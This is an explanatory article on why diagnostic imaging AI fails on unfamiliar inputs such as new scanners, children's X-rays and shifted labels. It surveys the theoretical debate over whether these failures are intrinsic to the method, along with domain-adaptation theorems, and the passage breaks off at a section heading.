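# Failures of Diagnostic Imaging AI on Unfamiliar Inputs, and When Delegating to It Is Safe

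## How diagnostic image models work and what makes an input unfamiliar

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and estimates whether a disease is present. Nearly all current systems use deep learning, in which developers fit a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to example images instead of writing rules for it. The published accuracy is high. Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, pooled studies from before 2020 and estimated that such software flags 97.6% of retinal photographs that show diabetic eye disease and clears 90.2% of those that do not. They warned that the studies used such different methods that the pooled figures may be too high. Many of the eye studies in their review tested the model only on images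 drawn at random from the same collection as the training images.

Hospitals use diagnostic image models on images that were not in the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is an image of a kind that was absent or very rare in training.

### Training, scores and thresholds

In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a model to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 509 training images from one Spanish regional network, each labeled with the correct diagnosis. They started with a model that others had trained on everyday photographs, kept most of it fixed, and adjusted only its last part, about 174,000 numbers.

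For each image, the network produces a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the score and the label into a penalty. Mai and Hall used the common cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a penalty of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The training program repeatedly nudges each of the network's adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The loss has no term for lungs or viruses, so the network can learn any feature that lowers the penalty, including a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

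Mai and Hall stopped training once results on a validation set of 56 images had failed to improve for five passes through the data, and they kept another 97 images for a final test. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, stress that developers should leave such a test set alone until training is over, since repeated use inflates the result. Even a clean test measures only how the model does on new images from the same source. Averaged over 31 runs, the plainly trained model put a random pair of images, one from each class, in the right order 88.6% of the time on the 97 test images and 82.7% of the time on 849 images from American and German sources.

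That figure is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with 0.5 as chance. It measures only ranking. To act on a score, someone has to choose an operating threshold, above which the output counts as positive. The threshold determines the sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the test flags) and the specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). Lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The right balance depends on how the software is used. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift*, point out that software that sorts urgent cases needs near-perfect sensitivity and can tolerate false alarms, whereas a replacement for a human reader should perform roughly like one.

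Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% chance of cancer, about one in five has it. A fault that halved every score would leave the model's AUC unchanged, but its probabilities would be wrong and many cancers would fall below the old threshold.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom are ill. The model flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. If the same model is used to screen 1,000 people, 1% of whom are ill, it flags 9 of the 10 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A positive result is then right in 9 of 108 cases, or about 8%.

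The model has not changed, and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor wherever it runs. That factor is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Odds that were 1 to 9 before the test become even, while odds of 1 to 99 rise only to 1 to 11. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of software for detecting high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, uses the term "prevalence trap" for what happens when developers validate a model on artificially balanced data and hospitals then use it to screen populations in which fewer than 1% have the disease.

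Negative results are more likely to be correct when the disease is rarer. Of the 820 patients the model clears at the clinic, 10 are ill; of the 892 it clears in the screening programme, one is. Most of the reassurance in the screening figure comes from the rarity of the disease, since someone who declared all 1,000 people in the programme healthy without looking at an image would be wrong only ten times. The figure is therefore a weaker argument than it seems for letting software clear screening images.

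### Shifts that can leave the ranking intact

A change in prevalence is the mildest kind of shift if nothing else changes. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) isolated its effect across 30 image-classification tasks, from chest X-rays to colonoscopy. They started with balanced development data and removed test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. As the mismatch grew, calibration error increased and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones, but AUC held steady. An adjustment that needed only an estimate of the new prevalence kept calibration error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Godau and colleagues also reviewed 53 publications that used the same datasets and found only one that mentioned recalibration.

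Their experiment changed how many patients were ill but not how the illness looked. Differences between hospitals are seldom that limited. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* observes that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies from place to place, and that different causes may produce different signs.

New scanners and new image-processing software can also leave a model's ranking of images intact while making its decision threshold unsuitable. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a breast-cancer model on images from a make of mammography machine that was absent from its training data. The model maintained its AUC, but its Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. They then adjusted the scores so that their distribution matched that of the original machine, without using any diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. This adjustment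 cannot change the order of the images, so the improvement came from correcting the mismatch between the scores and the threshold.

The same thing happened in British breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system silently alongside the normal service in London. Its AUC was 0.98, as it had been on older images. However, with a threshold based on data from 2016, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. Images also vary between machines of the same type. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* documents differences in processing software and settings between sites and over time across 498 British systems,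 but it did not measure the effect on any AI product.

A new threshold may not always be enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial product to 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With a common threshold, it flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and on GE machines but 65.7% on Philips machines, where its scores were much lower for everyone. A separate threshold for Philips machines raised their rate to 77.1%. The researchers still judged that performance poor and raised the possibility of withdrawing the software from some devices. But the Philips group included only 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the 77.1% runs from 60% to 90%, so it remains unclear whether the software also ranked Philips images less accurately.

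Resetting a threshold requires knowing why the scores moved, because a change of scanner can alter them in much the same way as a change in prevalence. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that corrections for prevalence assume nothing else has changed, while corrections for scanners fail if prevalence has changed too. For example, matching the new scores to the old distribution restores the former share of high scores, which is a mistake if more patients really are ill. The sample used for the reset also matters. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, setting the threshold on cancers from women of 55 or under and healthy controls from older women raised the estimated false-positive rate by 95% to 160%.

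### Shifts that damage the ranking

A change in the patients themselves can cause worse failures. Castro and colleagues show that, in theory, a model transfers to a new population if the relation between image and diagnosis is the same and the training data covered the range of patients it will be used on. There is no such guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data. They separately treat what they call manifestation shift, in which the disease itself shows up differently in the body. Nobody can correct for this shift without strong assumptions about what the difference is.

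Children's X-rays are a good test because much of the software on sale was built for adults. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, a product for adult chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 67.2% and a specificity of 91.1% on 2,273 films of patients up to 18. When the researchers excluded children aged two and under, and enlarged hearts as a finding, the figures rose to 86.4% and 97.9%. Both measures had been lower with these cases included, which points to a problem with the ranking rather than the threshold, since a badly placed threshold would have lowered one measure and raised the other. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* gives a likely reason, based on a similar product. The thymus, a gland that is normally large in small children, casts a shadow that the software may report as an enlarged heart.

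The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* covers a detector of lung nodules on CT that found 95.5% of nodules in adults, at a setting that allowed two false alarms per scan, and 53.1% in children. The children's nodules were about half as wide on average. A lower detection threshold would catch some of the missed nodules but cause more false alarms.

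Labelling practice can change even when the patients and machines stay the same. If one eye clinic refers patients with mild diabetic damage and another waits until it is moderate, both still rank severity in the same order, so adjusting the model's referral threshold is enough. But if "pneumonia" means a visible shadow at one hospital and a confirmed infection at another, no threshold will reconcile the labels, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy short of relabelling. Definitions also change over time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so a sepsis label in an older record means something different from one assigned under the current criteria.

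This kind of shift makes the evidence on all the others harder to interpret. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared chest X-ray models across several datasets and argued that the models failed to generalise because the labels shifted, not the images. If they are right, some apparent model failures at a new hospital arise because the same image would be labelled differently at the two hospitals.

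An input can also be unfamiliar because it shows a disease that the training data did not contain. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on chest X-rays that showed any of three common findings or none. They removed every image that showed any of six other findings, including fractures, collapsed lungs and lung lesions. When one of the missing diseases appeared next to a familiar one, the model could still tell that the film was abnormal. When it appeared alone, the model tended to report "no disease". The model's AUC on such films was only 0.028 lower than that of a model trained with the removed images but without their labels. But all six findings came from the same dataset as the familiar ones and often occur alongside them, so a model could do worse on a rarer condition. An unfamiliar artefact, such as a new type of implant, poses the same problem, because the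 network will return a score even though nothing in training has determined what that score should be.

A model moved to a new hospital can face several of these kinds of shift at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the researchers judged all five of Castro and colleagues' types of shift relevant to their model when they took it to new sites. For example, 36 of 78 cases were malignant in the original hospital's test set, compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital and 447 of 449 in an outside collection.

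### Degrees of delegation

The harm a wrong score can do depends on how the score is used. In the most cautious arrangement, the software marks suspicious regions for a clinician who reads every image. The mammography product in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* scores each finding from 1 to 100, marks those above a set level (60 by default) and gives the whole examination a risk grade from 1 to 10. Software can also order the worklist to put likely emergencies first. Someone still reads every scan, but a low score for an ill patient delays the reading, which may matter a great deal.

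Using the model as second reader delegates more work to it. Outside the United States, screening programmes generally have two people read each mammogram. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of them with software and sending disputed cases to a human panel. Human readings before the panel fell by 46.4%, while the panel's readings rose by 60.3%. If the software misses a cancer, one person still reads that mammogram, but if its threshold is set too low, it sends the panel many mammograms from healthy women.

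A hospital can go further and let the model clear normal cases without any clinician viewing the images, which is called autonomous reading. The error that Shi and colleagues describe is most harmful here, because if the model reports an unfamiliar disease as "no disease", no clinician sees the image and can catch the mistake. With full delegation, the model's positive results also stand without review, and in the screening example above, eleven out of every twelve people told they were ill would be healthy. Blum and colleagues let software recall women directly in their simulation, but noted that doing so in practice, without radiologists, would be neither ethically nor legally permissible.

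Do failures on unfamiliar images follow from learning by statistical association itself, or from narrow data, poor labels, weak testing and missing safeguards that developers and hospitals can fix? How much of an image reading can a hospital safely delegate when it cannot predict every kind of image the model will receive?

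## Theoretical arguments: intrinsic limit or engineering gap

The intrinsic-limit view is that failures on unfamiliar images follow from statistical learning itself and will persist despite better data and engineering. The engineering-gap view is that developers and hospitals can eliminate these failures. Both views have well-known defenders, but several of the arguments cited for one or the other prove only a weaker claim.

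### The case for an intrinsic limit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, set out the general argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). A neural network is usually accurate on images close to its training examples, because similar images tend to have similar diagnoses, but the training data does not determine its output on images far from those examples. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, and that they depend on the world staying much as it was during training. A hospital with different scanners and patients does not meet that condition.

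More data widens the range of cases on which the network is accurate, but according to this argument some patients will always fall outside it. Alex Bratt, a radiologist at Stanford, gave the example of gut malrotation in an editorial summarised by Health Imaging. In people with this condition the intestines lie in unusual positions, so an inflamed appendix can appear in the upper left of the abdomen. Bratt thinks an emergency radiologist who had never seen such a case would find it fairly easy to recognise, while there may be too few cases to train a network on. This is plausible, since the radiologist can combine her knowledge of appendicitis with her knowledge that bowels are sometimes misplaced, but Bratt did not measure how well radiologists do on such cases. He also objected that networks cannot take in clinical notes alongside images, but current general-purpose models accept both.

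Computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, makes the argument more precise. He separates questions about association (what does seeing one thing tell us about another?) from questions about intervention (what happens if someone changes something?) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise?). Answering questions about interventions from data about associations requires assumptions about causes, however much data there is. An essay in Quartz quotes him describing deep learning as "just curve-fitting".

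Suppose staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a marker on every film. The marker then predicts pneumonia, but using the machine on a healthy visitor would produce the marker without making the visitor ill. Training on films and labels alone gives a network no basis for treating the marker differently from a shadow in the lung, because relying on either reduces its training error. Moving the model to a new hospital resembles an intervention, since the machines, referral rules and staff all change at once. On Pearl's account, the old films alone cannot determine which associations will still hold at the new hospital.

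The philosopher Ramón Alvarado compares neural networks to pigeons. Trainers can quickly teach pigeons to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, according to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*. In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning*, Alvarado (2022) argues that even if a pigeon were more accurate than a radiologist, cheaper, and better at prediction, hospitals would still lack sufficient reason to trust it in the way some people propose to trust neural networks. So accuracy, cost and predictive power are not sufficient reasons to trust the networks either. Part of the problem is that neither a pigeon nor a computer can explain how it reached a verdict, which makes the verdict hard to question.

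Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work, and one could argue for treating the pigeon the same way. That argument depends on a record of success that will hold for the next patient, but Alvarado also argues that nobody has yet established the reliability of deep networks and that doing so faces fundamental challenges. This is a claim about what people can know, since a model could be excellent at a new hospital without anyone there being able to tell. It is a reason to withhold trust, and it is compatible with either view of why models fail.

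### The case for an engineering gap

Defenders of the engineering-gap view reply that the field has rarely given its models good data or a fair test. Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina's review, *Machine learning for medical imaging: methodological failures and recommendations for the future* (2022), traced slow progress to biased datasets, flawed evaluation and the incentive to optimise for publication. People can change all of these without inventing a new kind of learning.

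Weak testing can make a model appear to fail on new data even when no shift has occurred. If a model is right on 85 of 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 78% to 92%. Suppose a team builds twenty models, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and publishes the one that scores best. If the models' errors were independent, the winner would score about 92% by luck, then about 85% at the next hospital, even if the images there were exactly like the old ones. Models that share test images make overlapping errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it still inflates the published figure. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Varoquaux, Cheplygina and others, 2025) examines a related question, whether published claims to outperform earlier methods are valid.

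Inconsistent labels, which Cohen and colleagues blamed for losses between chest X-ray datasets, have a similar effect.

In an interview that Quartz quotes, Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, says that a model trained at Stanford's hospital can match radiologists there but degrade significantly at an older hospital down the street, which has an older machine and a slightly different imaging protocol. Any human radiologist, he says, could walk down the street and do just fine. Ng presents closing this gap as work that remains between a proof of concept and a product. Marcus could cite the same example as evidence of an intrinsic limit, so it does little to support one view over the other.

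Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made the most famous optimistic prediction in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Five years later, hospitals had not replaced radiologists. Quartz reports that the number of working US radiologists rose by about 7% between 2015 and 2019. HIFA's *Dr Bot*, a post on a health-information forum, puts their average income in 2025 at $520,000, more than 48% higher than in 2015.

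Such employment figures are a poor test of accuracy, though critics often treat them as a refutation. The forum post offers three explanations for the demand: models perform worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers are hesitant about fully autonomous products, and radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. Only the first relates to unfamiliar images. Hinton still holds his general position, but without a date it is much harder to test than his 2016 forecast. Quartz quotes a later remark that "Deep Learning will do everything", and in 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

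### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) gives reasons to be careful about calling it a mistake when a model relies on something no radiologist would use. People on both sides of the debate tend to call it one. Buckner starts from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but that a network misclassifies with great confidence. In the best-known case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

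Researchers first assumed that networks misclassified adversarial images because they had memorised random noise in the training set. Buckner draws on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that undermined this assumption. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. When the experimenters edited the training images to remove the features that made networks vulnerable, the resulting networks were harder to fool but also less accurate on natural images. The features carried real information, even though people could not see them.

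Buckner argues that useful information can still be an artefact. A viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light is, but the flare's shape is partly a product of the lens. He recalls a forest on a cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably set off a visual migraine. During his time there, the migraine aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a property of the forest. A medical equivalent would be a pattern that appears when one manufacturer's software processes images of diseased tissue, and that predicts the disease until the hospital changes the software.

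Other invisible features may be good signs of disease. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. A network might likewise detect a stable change in tissue that no radiologist can see. So a feature that makes no sense to a radiologist will not necessarily fail at the next hospital.

Buckner connects the difficulty of telling these cases apart to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, but the two descriptions imply different colours after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people favour "green" because evolution shaped their sense of similarity to follow properties that had proved useful. Neural networks have no such history, so the features they rely on need some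 other check.

Buckner proposes checking whether many different networks find the same feature, and whether acting on that feature changes anything else. Agreement between networks is weak evidence if they all trained on films from one hospital, because they could all find the same marker. But one of his examples is an artefact that researchers have corrected. Early image-generating networks left checkerboard patterns in their output, which researchers traced to a mismatch in how the networks enlarged images. If diagnostic artefacts have similar causes, engineers can find and remove them.

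### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Calling a limit intrinsic can mean that it applies to any learner, including humans. If two diseases look identical on an X-ray and only a blood test can distinguish them, neither a radiologist nor a machine can tell them apart from the X-ray alone. Such a limit is a reason to prefer the radiologist only if the radiologist has information that the machine lacks.

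They can also mean that the limit applies to any system that learns from associations alone. Pearl's argument has this form. A person who knows some anatomy is not bound by the limit, and a machine with the same knowledge or the ability to run experiments might not be either. A claim about association can therefore be correct without settling what diagnostic AI will be able to do, because developers can build systems that also learn in other ways.

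In the weakest sense, an intrinsic limit is one that comes with training today's usual networks in the usual way. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from pathology. The researchers imaged slices of prostate tissue in ten bands of infrared light, which reveal the tissue's chemistry, then photographed the same slices after applying the standard pathology stain. They trained the same type of network on each set of images to recognise tumours. Although the infrared images contained more information, the network trained on them had an AUC of 0.830 on new patients, against 0.908 for the network trained on stained tissue.

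The infrared images still contained the information. When the researchers used another network to turn them into imitation stained images and trained on those, the AUC rose to 0.894. They also replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and retrained. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, so the original network had gained almost nothing from the shapes in the tissue. Oh and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' tendency to learn the simplest pattern that separates the labels, which in infrared images is overall colour.

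This failure came from how the network was trained, since another method did much better with the same infrared images. That method also relied on information from outside those images, because its translating network had learned from real stained slices what tissue looks like to a pathologist. General-purpose methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem, so a standard fix may not work everywhere. The experiment covered one tissue and did not test the networks at other hospitals.

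### When two features part

The strongest theoretical result applies to any learner, and a small invented example illustrates it. A hospital has 1,000 chest films. Of these, 500 show both a shadow in the lung and a marker from the portable machine, and all 500 patients are ill. The other 500 films show neither, and those patients are healthy. One model calls a film positive if it shows the shadow, and another does so if it shows the marker. Both models are right on every film and would be right on any further film from that hospital.

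A new hospital supplies 400 films without diagnoses. Both features appear on 100 of them, neither on 100, only the shadow on 100 and only the marker on 100. If the patients with the shadow are the ill ones, the shadow model is right on every film and the marker model is wrong on 200, or 50%. If the patients with the marker are the ill ones, the results are reversed. The 1,000 labelled films and the 400 unlabelled ones are identical in both cases.

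No learning method can avoid this problem, because any answer it gives for a mixed film, one with only one of the features, is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Its errors on the 200 mixed films therefore total 200 across the two worlds, so in at least one world it makes at least 100 errors, or 25% of all the films. If every film at the new hospital were mixed, the error rate in at least one world would be at least 50%, no better than random guessing. Experimenters call the same problem underspecification when many models with equal test scores behave differently after a shift.

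Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version. Domain adaptation means using labelled data from one source to make predictions about another. They construct two ways of labelling the new data that no learner can tell apart using only the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data. For every learner, there is therefore a case in which it does no better than chance at least half of the time. The proof covers any procedure that turns those data into a rule, whether or not it uses a neural network. It would also cover a radiologist who could use nothing else she knew.

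The result holds even under the assumption that a given image would be equally likely to come from a patient with the disease at either hospital. In one example, the training data lie at odd-numbered points on a line and are all labeled 0, while the new data lie at the even-numbered points between them and are all labeled 1. This satisfies the assumption only because no point occurs in both sets. Detailed medical images present a similar problem because two patients almost never produce identical ones.

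In the invented case, a single confirmed diagnosis from a mixed film would show which feature illness follows, provided that it must follow one or the other. The theorem applies only to learners without labelled examples from the new site. Real differences between hospitals involve more than two possibilities, so a hospital would need more than one label, but it can obtain local labels by spending money and staff time.

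### The Ben-David bound

An earlier result states when a model will transfer well. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a fixed class of models, such as every setting of one network's adjustable numbers, and prove that for each model in the class

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Source error is the share of cases the model gets wrong at the old hospital, and target error is the share it gets wrong at the new one.

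The term ½d measures how much the two hospitals' images differ in ways that affect models of that class. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the old hospital's images and some share of the new hospital's. The largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs of models, is ½d. Two hospitals can use very different scanners and still have a small ½d if the scanners barely change how often any two models disagree. Estimating ½d requires images from both hospitals but no diagnoses.

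The last term, λ, is the total error of the best joint model, meaning the model in the class whose errors at the two hospitals have the smallest sum. If the hospitals define "pneumonia" differently, no model can be accurate at both, and λ is large. Measuring λ requires some diagnoses from the new hospital.

The proof takes three steps. A model's error at the new hospital is at most the best joint model's error there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement at the old hospital plus ½d, by the definition of ½d. The two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement at the old hospital is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

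In the invented case, if the class contains only the shadow model and the marker model, source error is 0. The two models give the same answers at the old hospital and different answers on half of the films at the new one, so ½d is 0.5. One of them makes no errors at either hospital, so λ is 0. The bound is therefore 50% for both models. The model that uses the wrong feature has exactly that error rate, but the other makes no errors, so a model can do far better than the bound.

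For real networks, the bound is usually too high to be useful. A bound above 100% holds for every model, so it gives no information about any particular one. When researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of images, the bound gains an extra term that grows with the VC dimension of the model class, which is the largest number of images that its models can label in every possible way. Suppose this dimension were 174,000, roughly the number of values that Mai and Hall adjusted in their small chest X-ray model. The published formula would then require about 13 billion unlabelled images from each hospital to reduce the extra term to 10 percentage points.

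The bound is more useful for identifying what to improve. Developers can reduce source error by training better, the divergence by collecting more varied images or standardising them, and λ by agreeing on what the labels mean. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture of new and old labelled data, weighted α and 1 − α. The gap between a model's weighted error and its error at the new hospital is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 0.35, the gap is at most 35 percentage points when α is 0 and 7 when α is 0.8. But giving a few local cases a heavy weight makes the result depend on which patients happened to be among them.

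### Measuring accuracy without diagnoses

Estimating a model's accuracy on its own unlabelled images might let a hospital do without a guarantee, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is in general as hard as finding the best possible model for that hospital. Without assumptions about the model, the hospital can work out the model's accuracy only if the old data, the new images and some assumption about the shift between them together determine how diagnoses relate to images at the new site.

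They illustrate the problem with two common assumptions that give different answers. In a version with simple numbers, 20% of patients at the old hospital are ill, and a shadow appears on the films of 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The model calls a film positive if it has the shadow and negative otherwise. At this hospital, 26% of films have the shadow, and the model is wrong about 10% of patients. At the new hospital, 50% of films have the shadow.

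If illness has become more common and still looks the same, half of the new patients must be ill, and the model still misdiagnoses 10% of all new patients. If instead the shadow has become more common but 69% of people who have it are still ill, then 36% of the new patients are ill, and the model misdiagnoses 17%. The hospital's images are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those images can estimate the error rate correctly in both.

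Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method. They use data from the old site to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy there. The estimated accuracy at the new site is the share of its cases above the same threshold. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They point out that, like every method, it must fail on some shifts. In the invented case with the marker, a model that was equally confident about every film would get an estimate of 100% in both worlds, but the estimate would be correct in only one of them.

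Unlabelled images can still show that something has changed. No film at the old hospital had a marker without a shadow, so software could in principle detect that combination as new, which is easier than determining what it means.

### What causal assumptions add

None of these results restricts how hospitals can differ. Castro and colleagues agree that without such restrictions, learning from the training data is arguably pointless, because performance at the new site can be arbitrarily poor. They respond by examining how the images and labels were produced, which limits how the data can change between sites.

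One theoretical argument starts from whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. One can tell which by imagining that the image was edited before anyone labelled it. A laboratory's report on a skin biopsy would stay the same, so the disease is the cause and the image its effect. A dermatologist's label of "suspicious", based on the photograph, might change, so the image is the cause of that label. A model trained on labels of the second kind learns to reproduce the labellers' habits.

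When the disease causes the image, the probability of a case breaks into three factors:

P(disease) × P(anatomy given disease) × P(image given anatomy)

A shift in prevalence changes P(disease). A disease that shows up differently in a new population changes P(anatomy given disease), and a new scanner changes P(image given anatomy). If only one factor has changed, developers can keep what the model has learned about the others. For example, if only prevalence has changed, they can weight each training case by the new frequency of its diagnosis divided by the old one.

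When people assign labels by looking at images, the joint distribution of the data is the product of P(anatomy), P(image given anatomy) and P(label given image). A different mix of patients changes P(anatomy), while a different labelling policy changes P(label given image). Castro and colleagues consider a change of policy harder to correct than a change of patients because it alters the distribution that the model estimates.

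Under such assumptions, a developer should make the model rely on the shadow rather than the marker. The disease produces the shadow by changing the lung. The marker is on the film because staff chose the portable machine for that patient, and a hospital with different habits will choose differently. But the assumptions can be wrong, and if the disease leaves a different trace in the new hospital's patients, the shadow may also be unreliable.

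The same reasoning shows how a dataset can create associations that do not exist among patients. Suppose curators keep only films that come from ill patients or contain an unusual artefact. Every film in the collection without the artefact then comes from an ill patient, so the artefact's absence predicts disease perfectly, though the two may be unrelated among all the hospital's patients. A network trained on the collection would learn this rule, and a test on held-out films from the same collection would confirm it.

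Causal methods have not yet delivered as much as the theory promises. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies that combine causal reasoning with transfer between sites in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*. They report that it is still unclear when researchers can reliably identify stable causal mechanisms across hospitals, especially if scanners, labelling and disease patterns all change together. Researchers have also done little to verify that the networks in these studies recover causes rather than associations that happened to be stable. Abdelsamea and colleagues also warn that forcing a model to ignore differences between hospitals can make it ignore differences between patients that matter for diagnosis.

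Pearl's argument rules out a system that finds its causal assumptions in associations alone, but a developer can supply assumptions from anatomy and physics and then train an ordinary network. This narrows the disagreement to whether people can supply enough outside knowledge in advance to cover patients and machines they did not think of.

### Why the theorems leave the question open

A worst-case theorem shows that for any given learner, some shift in the data will make it fail, but it doesn't show how often hospitals differ in that way. The proof gives equal weight to a world where illness tracks a printed marker and one where it tracks a shadow in the lung, although anyone who knows some medicine would consider the second more likely. Hospitals share human anatomy, the physics of X-rays, a limited number of equipment manufacturers and often the same textbooks.

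Ben-David and colleagues write in their impossibility paper that adaptation clearly works in practice, in animals and humans as well as in machines. If the theorem showed that machines could not cope with new hospitals, it would also show that newly qualified doctors could not.

The theorems imply that a company claiming its model will work at any hospital, without checking diagnoses there, must be relying on an assumption about how hospitals differ. It may be a good assumption, but a buyer can reasonably ask what it is and what evidence supports it, and that evidence has to come from hospitals.

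### What each view predicts

Both views predict that more diverse data will help, so an improvement at a new hospital does not show which is right. They differ on how well models will perform at hospitals and on diseases unlike those in the added data.

Some larger models have learned from medical text as well as images, so they might connect a rare disease with its written description. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested leading models of this type on difficult cases from real patients. Its expert graders identified 18 recurring kinds of failure, including accepting a patient history that conflicted with the film and interpreting the film to fit it. On one film with two fractures, two systems found both, one found the broken thigh bone but missed the broken kneecap, and three did not reach a correct diagnosis. Larger models evidently still make such errors, but the benchmark consists of hard cases,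 and human readers are also known to overlook a second fracture after finding the first.

For that reason, comparison with human readers is especially valuable. Ng and Bratt both assume that radiologists cope well with unfamiliar cases, but neither gives data. If radiologists lost as much accuracy as the model on the same cases, with the same clinical information, the likely cause would be the images or the labels, and the limit would apply to any learner. If they lost much less, the model would lack something that people have, though that alone would not show whether engineers could supply it. Curtis Langlotz, quoted in Knowable Magazine, calls machine and human intelligence "different kinds of intelligence", which suggests that the two may also find different cases unfamiliar. A fair comparison therefore has to include cases that are hard for people as well as cases that are hard for the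 model.

In the table, the intrinsic-limit view is the claim that learning from association alone is limited. It excludes limits on any learner, which would not distinguish machines from people, and limits of present practice, which engineers could remove.

| Test | Intrinsic-limit view expects | Engineering-gap view expects |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse training data | Gains on the kinds of variation that developers added, and similar losses on the next kind that nobody foresaw | Losses that keep shrinking, even at hospitals unlike those that supplied data |
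| Larger models | Better results on familiar cases, with confident errors persisting on cases far from the training data | Errors on unfamiliar cases that fall along with errors on familiar ones |
| Rare diseases | Accuracy that depends on the number of training examples and stays poor where there are almost none | Good accuracy from a few examples, once models can draw on broad prior training and medical text |
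| Failure detectors | Detection of images that look odd, but not of ordinary-looking images on which a learned association has broken | Detection of enough failures for clinicians to take over most of the cases that the model would get wrong |
| Human readers given the same unfamiliar cases | Much smaller losses for readers than for models, and a difference that persists as data improve | Losses for readers too where images or labels are at fault, and a remaining difference that closes as data and testing improve |

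## Experiments that show what the models rely on

The theorems don't establish whether a real network relies on the shadow or the marker. An experimenter can find out by changing one while keeping the other fixed, or by testing the network on patients among whom the two are no longer correlated.

### Recognising the hospital

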